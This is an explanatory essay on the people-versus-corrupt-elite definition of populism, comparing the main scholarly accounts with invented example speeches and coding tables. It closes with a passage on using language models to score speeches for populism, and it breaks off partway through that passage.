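# The people-versus-corrupt-elite frame in populist politics, and how much of it an AI could reproduce

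## What does the people-versus-corrupt-elite frame claim?

Populism is a view of politics in which a good people faces a corrupt elite and government should do what the people want. Politicians who have adopted it include Venezuela's socialist president Hugo Chávez, the anti-immigration nationalists of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), and the American farmers of the People's Party in the 1890s. They would have agreed on very little about money, land or borders, but they shared a view of who is to blame and who should rule. Most political scientists now use "populism" to mean that shared view. This is called the ideational approach because it defines populism by its ideas, while rival approaches define it by a type of leader, a strategy or a style.

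The word "Populist" began as an American nickname for members of the People's Party, whose name gave them no equivalent of "Republican" or "Democrat". *The non-European roots of the concept of populism* (Houwen, 2011) retells the story that a Democratic politician suggested it in October 1892, from the Latin *populus*. The story is doubtful, because a Kansas newspaper had printed the word the previous December. The party's founding programme, reproduced in History Matters' *The Omaha Platform*, already contained most of the frame. In it, the delegates declare that corruption "dominates the ballot-box, the Legislatures, the Congress", that the two big parties fight over "power and plunder", and that they mean to return the Republic to "the plain people". Historians later used the same English word for the Russian *narodniki*, radical intellectuals of the 1870s who went to the villages to teach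 the peasants socialism and, when that failed, to learn from them. In the 1950s, American scholars with fascism and Senator Joseph McCarthy fresh in mind began to write of populism as a danger to liberal democracy. By 1967 the term covered so much that the London School of Economics held a conference to define it. There the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, in *To Define Populism*, warned against a "Cinderella complex", the belief that because there is a shoe called populism, there must somewhere be a foot that fits it perfectly.

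### The definition, piece by piece

Different chapters of the book that came out of that conference called populism an ideology, a syndrome or a movement. Scholars came closer to agreement much later, around a definition by the political scientist Cas Mudde (2004). In *The Populist Zeitgeist*, he defined populism as an ideology that takes society to be "ultimately separated into two homogeneous and antagonistic groups", the pure people and the corrupt elite, and that wants politics to express the *volonté générale*, or general will, of the people. Schedler (2024), a critic of the definition, grants in *Again, What Is Populism?* that the approach built on it now dominates the field.

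The sentence combines several claims. People-centrism is the claim that ordinary people are virtuous and are the only rightful source of political authority. Anti-elitism is the claim that those who hold power are corrupt and serve themselves. The relation between the two groups is Manichaean, a term from an ancient religion that divided the world into light and darkness. Politics becomes a struggle between good and evil with no legitimate middle ground. On this view, opponents are wicked rather than merely people with different priorities, so, as Mudde points out, compromise can only corrupt.

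Readers tend to overlook the word "homogeneous", but it is an important part of the frame. Every democratic politician talks about the people. Populists add that the people are of one mind, and that quarrels between tenant and landlord, or between town and country, are shallow or were stirred up from above. They often accuse political parties of creating divisions where none existed. Populists also treat the elite as homogeneous, describing bankers, judges and editors who ordinarily compete with, sue and denounce one another as a single group with a single purpose.

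The idea of the general will comes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. In *Populism*, Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser explain his distinction between the general will and the "will of all". The will of all is the sum of what each person wants at a given moment. The general will is what the people want as a community, for their common interest, and counting individual preferences may not reveal it. Chávez expressed the idea in its pure form in the 2007 inaugural address: "All individuals are subject to error and seduction, but not the people".

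Populists who hold that the people cannot err have to explain why they lose elections. *Parsing populism*, an essay from the British think tank IPPR, gives two examples. After losing the Hungarian election of 2002, Viktor Orbán declared that "the nation cannot be in opposition". Andrés Manuel López Obrador, beaten in Mexico in 2006, called the right's victory "morally impossible". Both eventually accepted the result, but they had first set a true will of the people against the votes actually cast, which makes sense only if the general will is something other than a vote count.

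Scholars also find the general will the hardest part of the definition to handle. Schedler observes that many of them quietly drop it, because nobody is sure what it implies, and keep only the clash of people and elite. That looks like a mistake, because without the general will it is very hard to tell a populist from any democrat with a grievance against the government. Populists can treat disagreement as betrayal because they claim that the people have one will and that it is already known. Kustov and Dai (2025), in *Good to Know*, keep the idea under the name anti-pluralism, by which they mean the refusal to accept that several views can be equally legitimate. They list it as a defining feature of populism alongside people-centrism and moralized anti-elitism.

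### A moral line with movable contents

Populists distinguish the people from the elite on moral grounds, seeing the people as pure and authentic and the elite as neither. Researchers at the University of Oslo contrast this with socialism, which sets workers against owners because of their different positions in the economy. A socialist can still consider an owner a decent person.

Wealth and influence therefore do not determine whether someone belongs to the people or the elite. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser give the example of the Austrian Freedom Party, which regularly attacked "the media" for protecting the elite but made an exception for the *Kronen Zeitung*, a tabloid that almost one in five Austrians read. The paper was highly influential, but it supported the party, so the party treated it as a true voice of the people. Many activists in the Tea Party, a right-wing American movement,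 accepted free markets and getting rich in them, but complained that big business used its friends in Congress to rig the market against small firms, which they counted among the people.

Because the line between the people and the elite is moral, speakers can choose whom to put on each side to suit their country and purposes. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser find three usual meanings of "the people": the sovereign (those who ought to rule), the common people (those the educated and well-off look down on) and the nation. Most populists mix them. The meaning of "the elite" varies even more, if anything. The cases below come from the Omaha platform, from Mudde, and from Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser.

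| Speaker | The people | The elite |
|---|---|---|
| People's Party, United States, 1892 | "The plain people", above all farmers and workers | Both major parties, national banks, corporations |
| William Hague, British Conservative leader, 2001 | "Middle England" | The "condescending liberal elite" of Labour's London |
| Silvio Berlusconi, Italian prime minister | The citizens who had elected him | Judges, as servants of the Communists |
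| Pauline Hanson, One Nation party, Australia | Rural Australians proud of their settler heritage | Urban intellectuals |
| Evo Morales, president of Bolivia | The "mestizo" people | "European" elites |

The Argentinian theorist Ernesto Laclau thought this vagueness was the source of populism's strength. He saw "the people" as an "empty signifier", a term with so little fixed content that groups with different complaints can unite under it. Schedler objects that if the elite can be anybody, "populism" adds nothing to existing words such as anti-capitalism, anticlericalism or antisemitism. Schedler would reserve the word for attacks on the political establishment of a democracy, including officials, journalists and experts. This narrower usage is tidier, but it makes less practical difference than it might, because populists who attack bankers nearly always add that the bankers control the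 politicians.

The same elasticity explains why populism appears on both the left and the right. Mudde calls it a thin-centred ideology, the political theorist Michael Freeden's term for a small set of ideas that leaves most policy questions open. Someone who fully accepts populism knows whom to distrust but need not have a view on the right rate of income tax. Populists therefore almost always combine it with a fuller "host ideology", which supplies the policy programme.

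Chávez's host ideology was socialism. The people were above all the poor, the elite were the "neoliberal" masters of business and politics, and the remedy was socialist policy, with power passing directly to the poor. The AfD's host is nativism, the doctrine that a country belongs to its native group and that outsiders threaten it. Nativist populists set "our people" against a cosmopolitan elite that they say favours foreigners, and their remedy is to keep foreigners out. A sentence like "they have sold you out" would fit either platform. The host can also be free-market economics, as it was for Alberto Fujimori in Peru in the 1990s. People who credit or blame "populism" for a policy are therefore very often talking about the host ideology.

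### Two opposites, and a hospital

Mudde names two outlooks that populism excludes. One is elitism, which also divides society into a good group and a bad one, each uniform, but considers the elite superior and the people dishonest, vulgar and dangerous. Some elitists reject democracy outright, as the dictators Francisco Franco and Augusto Pinochet did. Others, such as the economist Joseph Schumpeter, accept a limited version in which the people have little say.

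Pluralism differs from both in denying that either group is uniform. Pluralists see society as many overlapping groups with different interests and opinions, most of them legitimate. They think politics has to reconcile these groups, mostly through compromise, which populists regard as corrupting.

Populism is compatible with some reliance on experts, so technocracy, rule justified by expert knowledge, is not simply a third opposite. Mudde cites Social Credit, a successful Canadian populist movement, which wanted the people to set the broad aims of policy and experts to devise the means without tampering with those aims. The definition therefore allows a populist to hand the execution of policy to specialists or, by inference, to a machine.

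An invented case shows how these outlooks sound. At a county hospital, the wait for a hip replacement has gone from 14 weeks to 31 in a year. An administrator might write:

> Two of our five operating theatres are out of use, and we have eleven nursing vacancies. The board should reopen both theatres by March.

A pluralist, looking at the same 31 weeks:

> Hip patients want more operating theatre time, and **so do cancer patients**. Nurses want manageable shifts, and taxpayers want the county to stay within budget. **All of them have a legitimate claim.** The county should bring them together and find **a compromise each can accept**.

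A technocrat:

> Queues are a scheduling problem, and **specialists know how to solve it**. They should set the operating lists, and **councillors and petitions should play no part**.

And a populist:

> **Decent, hard-working people** paid for this hospital all their lives. Now they lie awake in pain while **the crooks at the top**, the board and the councillors and the newspaper that covers for them, **look after their own**. **Everybody in this county wants the same thing**, and **only that gang stands in the way**.

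The administrator names a cause but blames no one. The pluralist also blames no one, and attributes the problem to too many reasonable claims on five theatres. The technocrat and the populist both think that a right answer exists and that bargaining gets in its way, but they disagree about who has the answer. In the last version, "decent, hard-working people" expresses the people-centrism. "Crooks at the top" and "look after their own" express the anti-elitism, and the list in the middle presents three separate institutions as one gang. "Everybody in this county wants the same thing" expresses the general will, and leaves out the competing claims of the cancer patients and the taxpayers. Anger doesn't make a version populist, since the first would still be administrative if the administrator shouted it.

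### What people mistake for it

In everyday speech, "populist" often just means popular. Kustov and Dai give the example of higher taxes on the wealthy, which many voters like. If a politician argues for them on grounds of revenue or fairness, without suggesting that the rich are a corrupt elite, the proposal is popular but not populist.

Journalists also use "populism" to mean crude, emotional simplification, or trying to win votes with giveaways such as a tax cut just before an election. Mudde thinks "demagogy" and "opportunism" describe these better. A promise to abolish hospital queues within a week, for example, is demagogic but need not mention an elite.

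Nativism causes the most confusion because so many of Europe's best-known populists are nativists. De Cleen (2017), in *Populism and nationalism*, distinguishes the two spatially. Populists draw a vertical line between the powerless below and the illegitimately powerful above, while nationalists draw a horizontal line between members of the nation and outsiders. A speaker who blames immigrants for the 31 weeks uses only the horizontal line. The complaint becomes populist when the speaker adds that those at the top let the immigrants in and despise the people who now have to wait. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser apply the same distinction to radical-right parties, attributing their exclusion of minorities to nativism rather than populism.

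Brubaker (2020), in *Populism and nationalism*, objects that this distinction is too clean. He argues that appeals to "the people" work by meaning the common folk, the sovereign and the bounded national community all at once. That is surely right about how speeches affect an audience, but it is a weaker objection to the distinction itself, since one sentence can make two claims and an analyst may still want to tell them apart.

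Mistakenly calling something populist does the most harm when it is ordinary criticism of corruption. Suppose the chair of the hospital board gave the contract for the theatre repairs to a brother-in-law, and the invoices prove it. Someone who publishes the invoices has made a true accusation of corruption, but not a populist one. To make it populist, the speaker would have to extend it from this chair to everyone who holds power, treat the theft as a sign of what such people are, and set against them a people who are honest and want one thing. A populist may do all that and still be right about the invoices. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser mention that Chávez accused Venezuela's economic elite of frustrating his government, and that Alexis Tsipras, the left-populist Greek prime minister, said much the same of "lobbyists and oligarchs". They add that neither charge was unfounded. Transparency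 International, which campaigns against corruption, also accepts that populists' denunciations are often valid.

Evidence from election campaigns supports the distinction. Engler's *It's not just populism! Politicising corruption in election campaigns* examined 170 party campaigns in Central and Eastern Europe between 2000 and 2016. Parties that talked more about corruption tended to attack the establishment more, but the correlation was 0.48, so each explains less than a quarter of the variation in the other. A sizable group of parties campaigned against corruption without any anti-establishment rhetoric. These were pro-European parties of the economic right, which had good reason to look competent on an issue that the European Union and the International Monetary Fund were pressing.

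Schedler would go further and make falsehood part of the definition of populism. Bernardo Arévalo, who won the presidency of Guatemala, described the country's political elite as corrupt and undemocratic in what Schedler calls typical populist discourse. Scholars and outside observers agreed with the description, so they called him a democratizer. On Schedler's account, a populist is someone who says such things about a working democracy, where they are untrue. This definition captures how people really use the word, but Schedler admits that it has a serious drawback. Nobody can call a speech populist until they have judged for themselves the regime it attacks, and honest observers will disagree about regimes in the grey zone between democracy and autocracy.

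Under Mudde's definition, populist speakers divide the country into one pure people and one corrupt elite and claim to know the people's single will. Arévalo's charge that a particular elite was corrupt does not meet that standard by itself, however harsh the wording. Researchers can therefore score speeches for populism from what was said, and leave auditors and courts to determine whether the alleged corruption happened.

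## Does populism need a leader, or only an idea?

Scholars disagree about whether populism requires a dominant leader, such as Chávez, Orbán or Donald Trump, or only often has one. Kurt Weyland, a political scientist who studies Latin America, thinks populism is a way for one person to win and use power. Scholars who define it by its ideas or language think a party, or a crowd in a city square, can be populist without a leader. Laclau thought a populist movement needs a name to unite under, but his readers still argue over whether that name has to belong to a living leader.

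### An idea anybody can pick up

In the ideational approach, populism often has a leader but doesn't need one. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser point out that populists have organised both as loose social movements and as tightly run parties. Their leaders vary widely, and share only a carefully made image as the voice of the people. Voters who have never been to a rally can also believe that a crooked elite is robbing honest people, and researchers can look for that belief before any politician appeals to it. If populism were defined by its leaders, researchers couldn't count that belief as populist until a politician had begun to appeal to it.

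If the people have a single will, and counting votes may not reveal it, somebody still has to say what it is. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser cite the political theorist Margaret Canovan, who wrote that a politician in this scheme must be enlightened enough to see the general will and charismatic enough to make citizens want it. A committee could announce the people's will, but it is easier to believe in a single will when one person announces it. That may be why leaders are so common among populists, but it is no reason to include a leader in the definition of populism.

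Paris Aslanidis, a political scientist at Yale, agrees that populism can do without a leader but rejects the word "ideology". In *Is populism an ideology?* (2016), he proposed that populism is a frame, a term sociologists of protest use for a way of presenting events that identifies what is wrong and who is to blame. The populist frame presents a grievance as something an elite has done to the sovereign people. A speaker can use it in one speech and drop it in the next.

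One of his reasons is that ideologies contain policies and populism has none of its own. Mudde answers by calling populism "thin-centred". Aslanidis replies that if an ideology can be that thin, vegans and opponents of vaccination have one as well. Benjamin Moffitt adds in the Comparative Politics Newsletter (2016) that Freeden, who coined the term, has himself rebuked scholars for applying it to populism. Schroeder (2020) makes the opposite complaint in *The Dangerous Myth of Populism as a Thin Ideology*, considering it an open question whether populism is a full ideology, with a comprehensive programme and staying power. These objections damage the label more than the definition, because someone could delete "thin-centred ideology" from Mudde's sentence and still know what to look for in a speech.

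Aslanidis also argues that populist behaviour comes in degrees and that the ideology view fails to acknowledge this. The objection is logically weak, since people can also hold an ideology such as socialism to different degrees. It also doesn't match how many researchers work. *Toward a Three-Dimensional Understanding of Populism* describes a large database whose coders score each speech from 0 to 2 and require some notion of a popular will before they call a speech populist. The objection is stronger against classifying whole parties as populist or non-populist, because a party keeps its label however its leaders talk that year.

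Aslanidis's best reason for not treating populism as an ideology is that an ideology is something a person believes, and nobody can check what a politician believes. In *Major Directions in Populism Studies*, Aslanidis (2020) illustrates this with the American presidential election of 1896. William Jennings Bryan ran as a Democrat with the endorsement of the People's Party, which he never joined. He was well educated, the son of a senator and judge. His Republican opponent, William McKinley, came from a humble rural family and had not finished college. McKinley had sought the nomination under the motto "McKinley against the bosses" and boasted that his economics owed more to the potter's experience than to the professor's learning. McKinley had the more populist background, but everyone remembers Bryan as the populist. Aslanidis thinks they are right, because Bryan told crowds that a self-serving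 elite on the Eastern Seaboard had stripped the people of their sovereignty. We can classify that speech as populist without knowing whether Bryan meant it.

Scholars who call populism a "frame" and those who call it an "ideology" therefore disagree less than it seems. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser include people who speak of a populist "discourse" in the ideational camp. Both sides would identify mostly the same sentences in Bryan's speeches as populist, and neither would ask how many followers he had or how he commanded them.

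### How three complaints become one people

Laclau argued that "the people" does not exist until somebody assembles it. *On the Ambiguities of Laclauian Populist Leadership* (Kusumoto, 2025) reconstructs this process from Laclau's book *On Populist Reason* and illustrates it with a city facing unemployment, soaring utility bills and crime.

A laid-off welder wants work, a pensioner can't pay the gas bill, and a shopkeeper wants police on the street. Laclau calls each of these a demand, meaning a dissatisfaction that somebody takes to an authority. If the council opens a retraining scheme, helps with the bill and hires more officers, all three are satisfied and no populism results.

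Suppose the council does nothing. The three start to notice one another and realize that the one thing they have in common is that nobody has listened to them. Laclau calls this link a "chain of equivalence". The link is thin, since the welder is no more interested in gas prices than before and the demands are as different as they were.

They also need somebody to blame, and the same three grievances can be blamed on different groups. One speaker blames a council that neglects its citizens. Another blames immigrants, who supposedly take the jobs, push up demand for gas and commit the crimes. What sort of "people" the three belong to depends on which explanation is accepted. Ideational scholars would call the second explanation nativist rather than populist, unless it also blamed the council.

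Shared anger at a shared enemy still isn't enough to make a group that can act. Laclau thought one demand also has to come to stand for all the others. "Jobs" on the placards gradually comes to mean a city that treats its residents as citizens, so the pensioner, who retired years ago, marches behind it too. As the word covers more people, it loses its original meaning and has less to do with specific policies such as retraining schemes.

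A single word can unite three local complaints, but probably not thirty from all over a country, some of which contradict one another. A leader's name can unite them because it has no content for them to conflict with. Kusumoto's example is Trump, whose name brought together xenophobic nationalists, cultural conservatives, financiers who wanted freer markets, and miners who wanted compensation for jobs those markets had destroyed.

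Laclau's favourite case was Juan Perón, the Argentinian president whom a coup drove into exile in 1955. If Laclau's history is right, Perón's name united his supporters better while he was away than after he returned. From abroad, he could influence politics only by unofficial means such as personal letters, which recipients could interpret fairly freely, so groups with incompatible aims could all agree with him. In 1973 he came back and had to govern. His decisions were no longer vague enough for everybody to interpret favourably, and the factions quarrelled. After his death in 1974 they fought openly until the army took over in 1976.

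Laclau seems to say that populism needs a leader when he writes that uniting a group around an individual "is inherent to the formation of a 'people'". Kusumoto reads this as a claim about a role that something must fill, and argues that a demand could fill it as well as a person. That reading makes the theory consistent but loses some of the sentence's plain meaning.

Many critics have found Laclau's theory authoritarian because it seems to make the people's unity depend on devotion to one figure. Laclau drew his defence from Sigmund Freud. Freud had argued that the members of a group identify with one another because they all idealise the same leader, but he also remarked that a leader often needs only to show the followers' own typical qualities in an especially clear form. Laclau relied on this second point, since followers can judge such a leader by the resemblance and withdraw their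 support when it fades. He therefore placed groups on a scale from pure love of the leader to full organisation, with every real group somewhere in between.

This answers the charge that Laclau's theory requires a dictator, but Kusumoto concedes that Laclau said almost nothing about how to stop a symbolic leader from becoming a domineering one. The left-wing Spanish party Podemos is an awkward example. Hans-Georg Betz recounts in the Comparative Politics Newsletter that a small circle of academics founded it in 2014, partly on Laclau's ideas. They wanted to unite the anger behind the 15-M protests of 2011, a spontaneous movement against austerity, by setting *la gente* (the people) against *la casta* (the caste). They chose Pablo Iglesias as leader because he was good on television, and within months the party won almost eight per cent of the Spanish vote in the European elections. Podemos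 is only one case, but power gradually collected in Iglesias's hands even though the party's founders had read Laclau's theory.

### One person and an unorganised following

*The Populist Threat to Democracy* (Weyland, 2024) treats the leader as essential to populism, which it defines as personalistic, usually charismatic leadership that rests on direct, uninstitutionalised ties to a varied and mostly unorganised mass of followers.

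Each part of that does some work. An ordinary party leader depends on branches, regional bosses and perhaps trade unions, who carry messages in both directions and can get rid of the leader. A populist in Weyland's sense speaks past all of them to the public, appoints personal loyalists and runs the movement at will. The arrangement gives the leader great freedom and very little security, because followers who never joined anything can drift away as easily as they came. The leader therefore has to keep stirring them up, and does it by picking fights. Politics becomes a war against dangerous enemies, and the followers rally. (Whether charisma really produces such loyalty is a separate matter, with evidence of its own.)

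In the ideational account, politicians attack courts and parliaments because they believe, or at least say, that the people's will is supreme. In Weyland's account, politicians attack these institutions for getting in their way, and talk of a corrupt elite is one of the tools they use.

In *Populism as a political strategy*, Weyland (2024) defends the approach on practical grounds, arguing that so many populists now hold office that scholars need to know how they govern as well as how they talk. If populism is one person's pursuit of power, it should be most dangerous where institutions are weak and where a crisis, or a windfall such as oil money, gives that person overwhelming support. Weyland's earlier study of thirty populist governments in Latin America and Europe found that democracy had died under 20 per cent of them, much less often than the alarm after 2016 suggested.

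Several European parties are hard to explain if populism depends on one particular leader. Aslanidis lists the Front National in France, the Swiss People's Party, the Vlaams Belang in Belgium, the Lega in Italy and the Austrian Freedom Party. By 2020 these parties had been fighting elections for thirty or forty years under a succession of leaders. Aslanidis also complains that nobody has used a control group. Popular leaders may help every kind of party, in which case their effect is not specific to populism.

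Weyland replies by excluding the European cases. In a 2017 chapter that Aslanidis quotes, he suggested that much of Europe's radical right "may be a different 'political animal'". In his view, its parties are too institutional and too unsuccessful to qualify, and their leaders are dogmatists, whereas true populists are opportunists. This position is consistent, and Aslanidis admits that it may be partly right, since journalists and scholars do call too many right-wing radicals populists. But it has a serious drawback, because it excludes the parties that most Europeans mean by the word.

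Aslanidis has a more mundane explanation of the disagreement. Scholars in Latin America focus on individuals because countries there have presidents, while scholars in Europe focus on parties because most countries there have parliaments. The French presidential election of 2017 fits this explanation fairly well. The press called Marine Le Pen, who had an established party behind her, the populist. Yet Emmanuel Macron ran as an outsider against the establishment, with a party that barely existed apart from him, and even accepted the word "populist" if it meant talking to people comprehensibly and without intermediaries.

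Rueda (2020), in *Is Populism a Political Strategy?*, accuses Weyland's school of normative bias and of fixating on leaders. Weyland's prose gives the charge of bias some support, since it calls leaders "power-hungry" and attributes "nefarious designs" to them before presenting evidence. The definition's circularity seems a more serious problem. Measuring how often talk of a corrupt elite ends in one-person rule requires defining the two separately, because if populism is defined as having such a leader, every case will have one by definition.

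### Manners, and the claim to be the only voice

Other scholars focus on how populists perform. Pierre Ostiguy defines populism as the "flaunting of the low" in politics, where "low" covers accent, slang, gestures, dress and a taste for quick personal decisions. He treats high and low as a dimension separate from left and right, and what counts as low varies with each country's history. Moffitt illustrates the contrast with Hillary Clinton's gravity and composure and Trump's bullying, anecdotes and coarse language.

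Moffitt studied 28 leaders whom scholars generally accept as populists and found that their styles shared an appeal to the people against the elite, "bad manners", and the performance of crisis, breakdown or threat. Chávez warned of an American conspiracy, and Geert Wilders of the Islamisation of the Netherlands. Leaders use the sense of crisis to justify acting quickly, without consultations and reviews.

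Weyland objected in 2001 that "political style" is too broad and ill-defined to be much use. Moffitt's three conditions are a fair answer to that, but they raise a different problem. A politician in a grey suit could deliver the populist speech about the county hospital in a level voice and perfect grammar. Moffitt calls bad manners a necessary condition, so he would have to say that this isn't populism. He also says that populism comes in degrees, which suggests that the speech is just less populist than it might be. That verdict is more plausible, but then bad manners seem to strengthen populism rather than being necessary for it. Moffitt's evidence also can't show whether populism needs a leader, because he studied only leaders, choosing them over movements and parties as the most visible performers.

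Jan-Werner Müller, a political theorist at Princeton, argues in the Comparative Politics Newsletter that populists are distinguished by their claim that "they, and only they, represent the people". In his view, manners and anger don't identify a populist, and neither does criticism of elites, since every American presidential candidate runs against Washington. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the Turkish president, told his critics, "We are the people. Who are you?" Nigel Farage called the vote to leave the European Union a "victory for real people", which seemed to exclude the 48 per cent who voted to remain.

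Müller's claim is close to the idea of the general will, but it also concerns who gets to say what the people want. In July 2016 Erdoğan, who had himself asked for the return of the death penalty, asked what his people wanted and answered that they wanted the death penalty. Müller's claim also explains why it is useless to point out that Trump is a billionaire or that Wilders has spent his whole adult life in parliament. Each claims to be the only faithful representative of ordinary people, not to be an ordinary person himself.

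Müller's test requires someone to make the claim, but that can be a party as well as a person. He accepts the odd consequence that the test may leave out movements that called themselves populist, possibly including the American farmers who gave us the word. He answers that no one expects a definition of socialism to include the National Socialists. That is a fair answer, but a harder problem is that politicians seldom say "only we" explicitly. Farage didn't, so a listener has to decide whether he said "real people" to exclude others from the people or out of exuberance on the night of his victory.

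### Where the accounts part

All these scholars treat talk of the people against the elite as characteristic of populism. This includes Weyland, who describes leaders who claim a monopoly on the will of the people and denounce their opponents as corrupt and selfish. The scholars therefore agree on many cases, such as Chávez, who is a populist by all their definitions.

The two accounts do disagree about two cases, one of them hypothetical. Occupy Wall Street, the protest movement that camped in New York's financial district in 2011, had an enemy and a slogan, "We are the 99 per cent", but no leader. Nayib Bukele, the president of El Salvador since 2019, has a huge personal following and so little fixed doctrine that Weyland calls him "ideologically shifty". Ideational scholars expect populists to borrow their policies, so they don't see changes of policy as a problem. The accounts would disagree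 about Bukele only if he stopped talking about a corrupt elite and asked for support only because he had made the streets safer. Most of the verdicts below are inferences from the definitions.

| Account | Occupy Wall Street | Bukele without the talk of a corrupt elite |
|---|---|---|
| Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser | Populist, if it claimed a single popular will | No longer populist |
| Aslanidis | Populist | No longer populist |
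| Laclau | Populist, if a slogan can do the work of a leader's name | Populist only while his name still unites people against an enemy |
| Weyland | Not populist | Still populist |
| Moffitt | Populist, if its manners were bad enough | No longer populist |
| Müller | Populist only if it denied that others could speak for the people | Still populist, if he treated all rivals as illegitimate |

According to Barrios Suvelza's *Is populism a kind of ideology*, the political theorist Nadia Urbinati takes a position between these, holding that Occupy used populist discourse without becoming populism. Aslanidis would find that perverse, because the People's Party grew out of a grassroots movement, the Farmers' Alliances. But the distinction between populist talk and a populist bid for power is useful even to people who would draw it elsewhere. Kusumoto observes that movements with a clear leader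 seem to have had more success in taking power than those without.

So the idea can exist without a leader, and a leader of Weyland's kind could exist without the idea, at least for a while. A researcher who read only transcripts would conclude that the imaginary Bukele had suddenly stopped being a populist, but Weyland would see no change, because he looks at how a leader holds on to followers and power.

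## How can a speech be tested for the frame?

The simplest test is to have a computer count how often terms from a researcher's list, such as "elite", "corrupt" and "the people", appear in a speech. This test fails on the populist speech about the county hospital because the speaker used none of those three terms. The speaker instead attacked "the crooks at the top" and "that gang", and praised "decent, hard-working people".

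Counting words can also make a passage look populist when it isn't. *The Sound of Populism* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage from Andrew Jackson's 1829 inaugural address about a government run "for the good of the people" and "regulated by their will". A word list would give the passage a high score, but Jackson attacks no elite in it, and the only enemy is foreign.

Longer lists help up to a point. Wang and colleagues also print hand-labelled sentences from German parliamentary debates. In one, a speaker praises the lorry driver who exposed a scandal over rotten meat and the nurse who spoke out about abuses at work. The annotators marked it as people-centric, but a list that caught it would probably also catch many ordinary debates on road haulage. Lists also take a lot of work to build, and each language needs its own. In *Populism Meets AI*, Jung, Chatterley and colleagues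 (2025) give this as the reason early studies covered few countries and seldom compared regions.

### Reading the whole speech

Political scientists test speeches for the frame using holistic grading, a method educational psychologists use for essays. Instead of counting particular words, the grader reads the whole text, compares it with sample texts that already have marks, and gives one overall mark. *The Ideational Approach to Populism* (Hawkins and Rovira Kaltwasser, 2017) describes how coders read each speech in its original language and score it from 0 to 2. A speech scores 0 if it lacks a conspiring elite, a single popular will, or both. It scores 1 if both are clearly present but weak or inconsistent, and 2 if the speaker uses both throughout, along with extras such as a bellicose tone.

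The Global Populism Database uses this method and covers two decades of speeches by presidents and prime ministers in dozens of languages. Its coders learn the scale from seven training speeches. Jung and colleagues added three more (by Abbott, Cruz and López Obrador) to fill gaps in the scale.

| Speaker | Occasion | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tony Blair | Meeting of a European development bank | 0.0 |
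| George W. Bush | Address to Congress after the attacks of 11 September 2001 | 0.0 |
| Barack Obama | State of the Union address | 0.3 |
| Tony Abbott | Campaign launch, Australia | 0.5 |
| Ted Cruz | Campaign stop, United States | 0.8 |
| Stephen Harper | Address on a government accountability law, Canada | 1.0 |
| Andrés Manuel López Obrador | Inauguration, Mexico | 1.3 |
| Sarah Palin | Tea Party convention | 1.5 |
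| Robert Mugabe | World summit on sustainable development | 1.7 |
| Evo Morales | Speech after an uprising, Bolivia | 2.0 |

Bush scored zero for the speech in which he told other countries that they were either with the United States or with the terrorists. The speech divided the world sharply into good and evil, but the evil was a foreign terrorist network rather than an elite that had betrayed the people, which presumably explains the score.

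Coders also learn six categories of populist language, each with a pluralist counterpart. An invented speech shows how they work. A candidate for an island council is talking about the ferry:

> This island has paid for that ferry in fares and taxes, and we have been patient. Last November the company cut the winter sailings from six a day to two. For twenty years the directors have dined with the ministers whose job is to watch them, and together they fixed this for their own good, long before they asked anybody here. Every one of you wants a boat that runs, just as your grandparents did. Four sailings a day would cost £310,000 a year. Some councillors have honest worries about that, and I want to hear them. We vote in March. If I lose, I'll come back in April with better figures.

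The counterparts in the table follow Hawkins and Rovira Kaltwasser's description of pluralism where it covers the point, and otherwise reverse the populist category.

| Populist category | Pluralist counterpart | The ferry speech |
|---|---|---|
| Manichaean vision: politics is good against evil | There is some good in opponents, and most problems are nobody's plot | Mixed: wicked directors, but councillors with "honest worries" |
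| Cosmic proportions: the issue is a turning point in history | The issue matters here and now | Pluralist: the subject is a timetable |
| Populist notion of the people: ordinary folk are good and share one will | Citizens have many interests, and majorities shift | Populist: "every one of you" wants the same |
| Elite as conspiring evil | People in power can be wrong without conspiring | Populist: they "fixed this between them" |
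| Systemic change: the whole order must go | Particular policies need changing | Pluralist: the candidate wants two more sailings |
| Anything goes: rules must not stand in the people's way | Opponents have rights, and procedures bind everyone | Pluralist: the candidate will accept a lost vote |

A coder scores the speech as a whole instead of adding up the rows. Both essential elements are clearly there, but the candidate drops them halfway through to discuss costs, so the score would probably be a little under 1. Without the sentence about the dinners, the score would fall to 0, however warmly the candidate praised the islanders. If the candidate ended instead by promising to sweep out the whole ministry, with or without a vote, before it strangled every island in the country, the score would rise towards 2.

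Two people who grade speeches this way usually agree, but raw percentages overstate how reliably they do. Hawkins and Rovira Kaltwasser had pairs of coders grade presidential speeches from twentieth-century Argentina, Chile and Peru, and the pairs agreed at least 83 per cent of the time. But most of the speeches contained little populism, and two coders who both give nearly every speech a 0 will often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect, and researchers usually want at least 0.8. Alpha was 0.68 to 0.86 for Chile, 0.78 for Peru and 0.41 to 0.67 for Argentina.

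The results are still believable, partly because some of them were unwelcome to other scholars. Perón scored high in the 1940s but 0.0 after he returned from exile in 1973. Salvador Allende, the socialist president of Chile whom scholars seldom call a populist, scored as one. Carlos Menem of Argentina, whom Weyland considers a model populist, attacked a corrupt oligarchy in his 1989 campaign but hardly mentioned it once he was president.

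### Language models as graders

Holistic grading is slow because coders need to know the language and the country's politics, complete the training and read long speeches. Jung and colleagues, including Hawkins, therefore gave language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, the same training. Their prompt explained the definition and the scale, and worked through the ten training speeches with the reasons for each score. It was about 65,000 tokens long, roughly the length of a short novel. Each model then graded each of twelve speeches five times. There were four speeches each by the British prime minister David Cameron, Erdoğan and Milo Đukanović of Montenegro. For each leader, the set included a campaign speech, a famous speech, one to an international audience and one at a ribbon-cutting.

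The main measure of success was the intraclass correlation, which shows how closely two graders' scores for the same speeches match. It is stricter than ordinary correlation. Suppose a human gives three speeches 0, 0.5 and 1.5, and a model gives them 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. The ordinary correlation is 1, because both sets of scores rise by the same amounts from speech to speech. But the intraclass correlation is 0.82, because the model scores every speech half a point higher than the human does.

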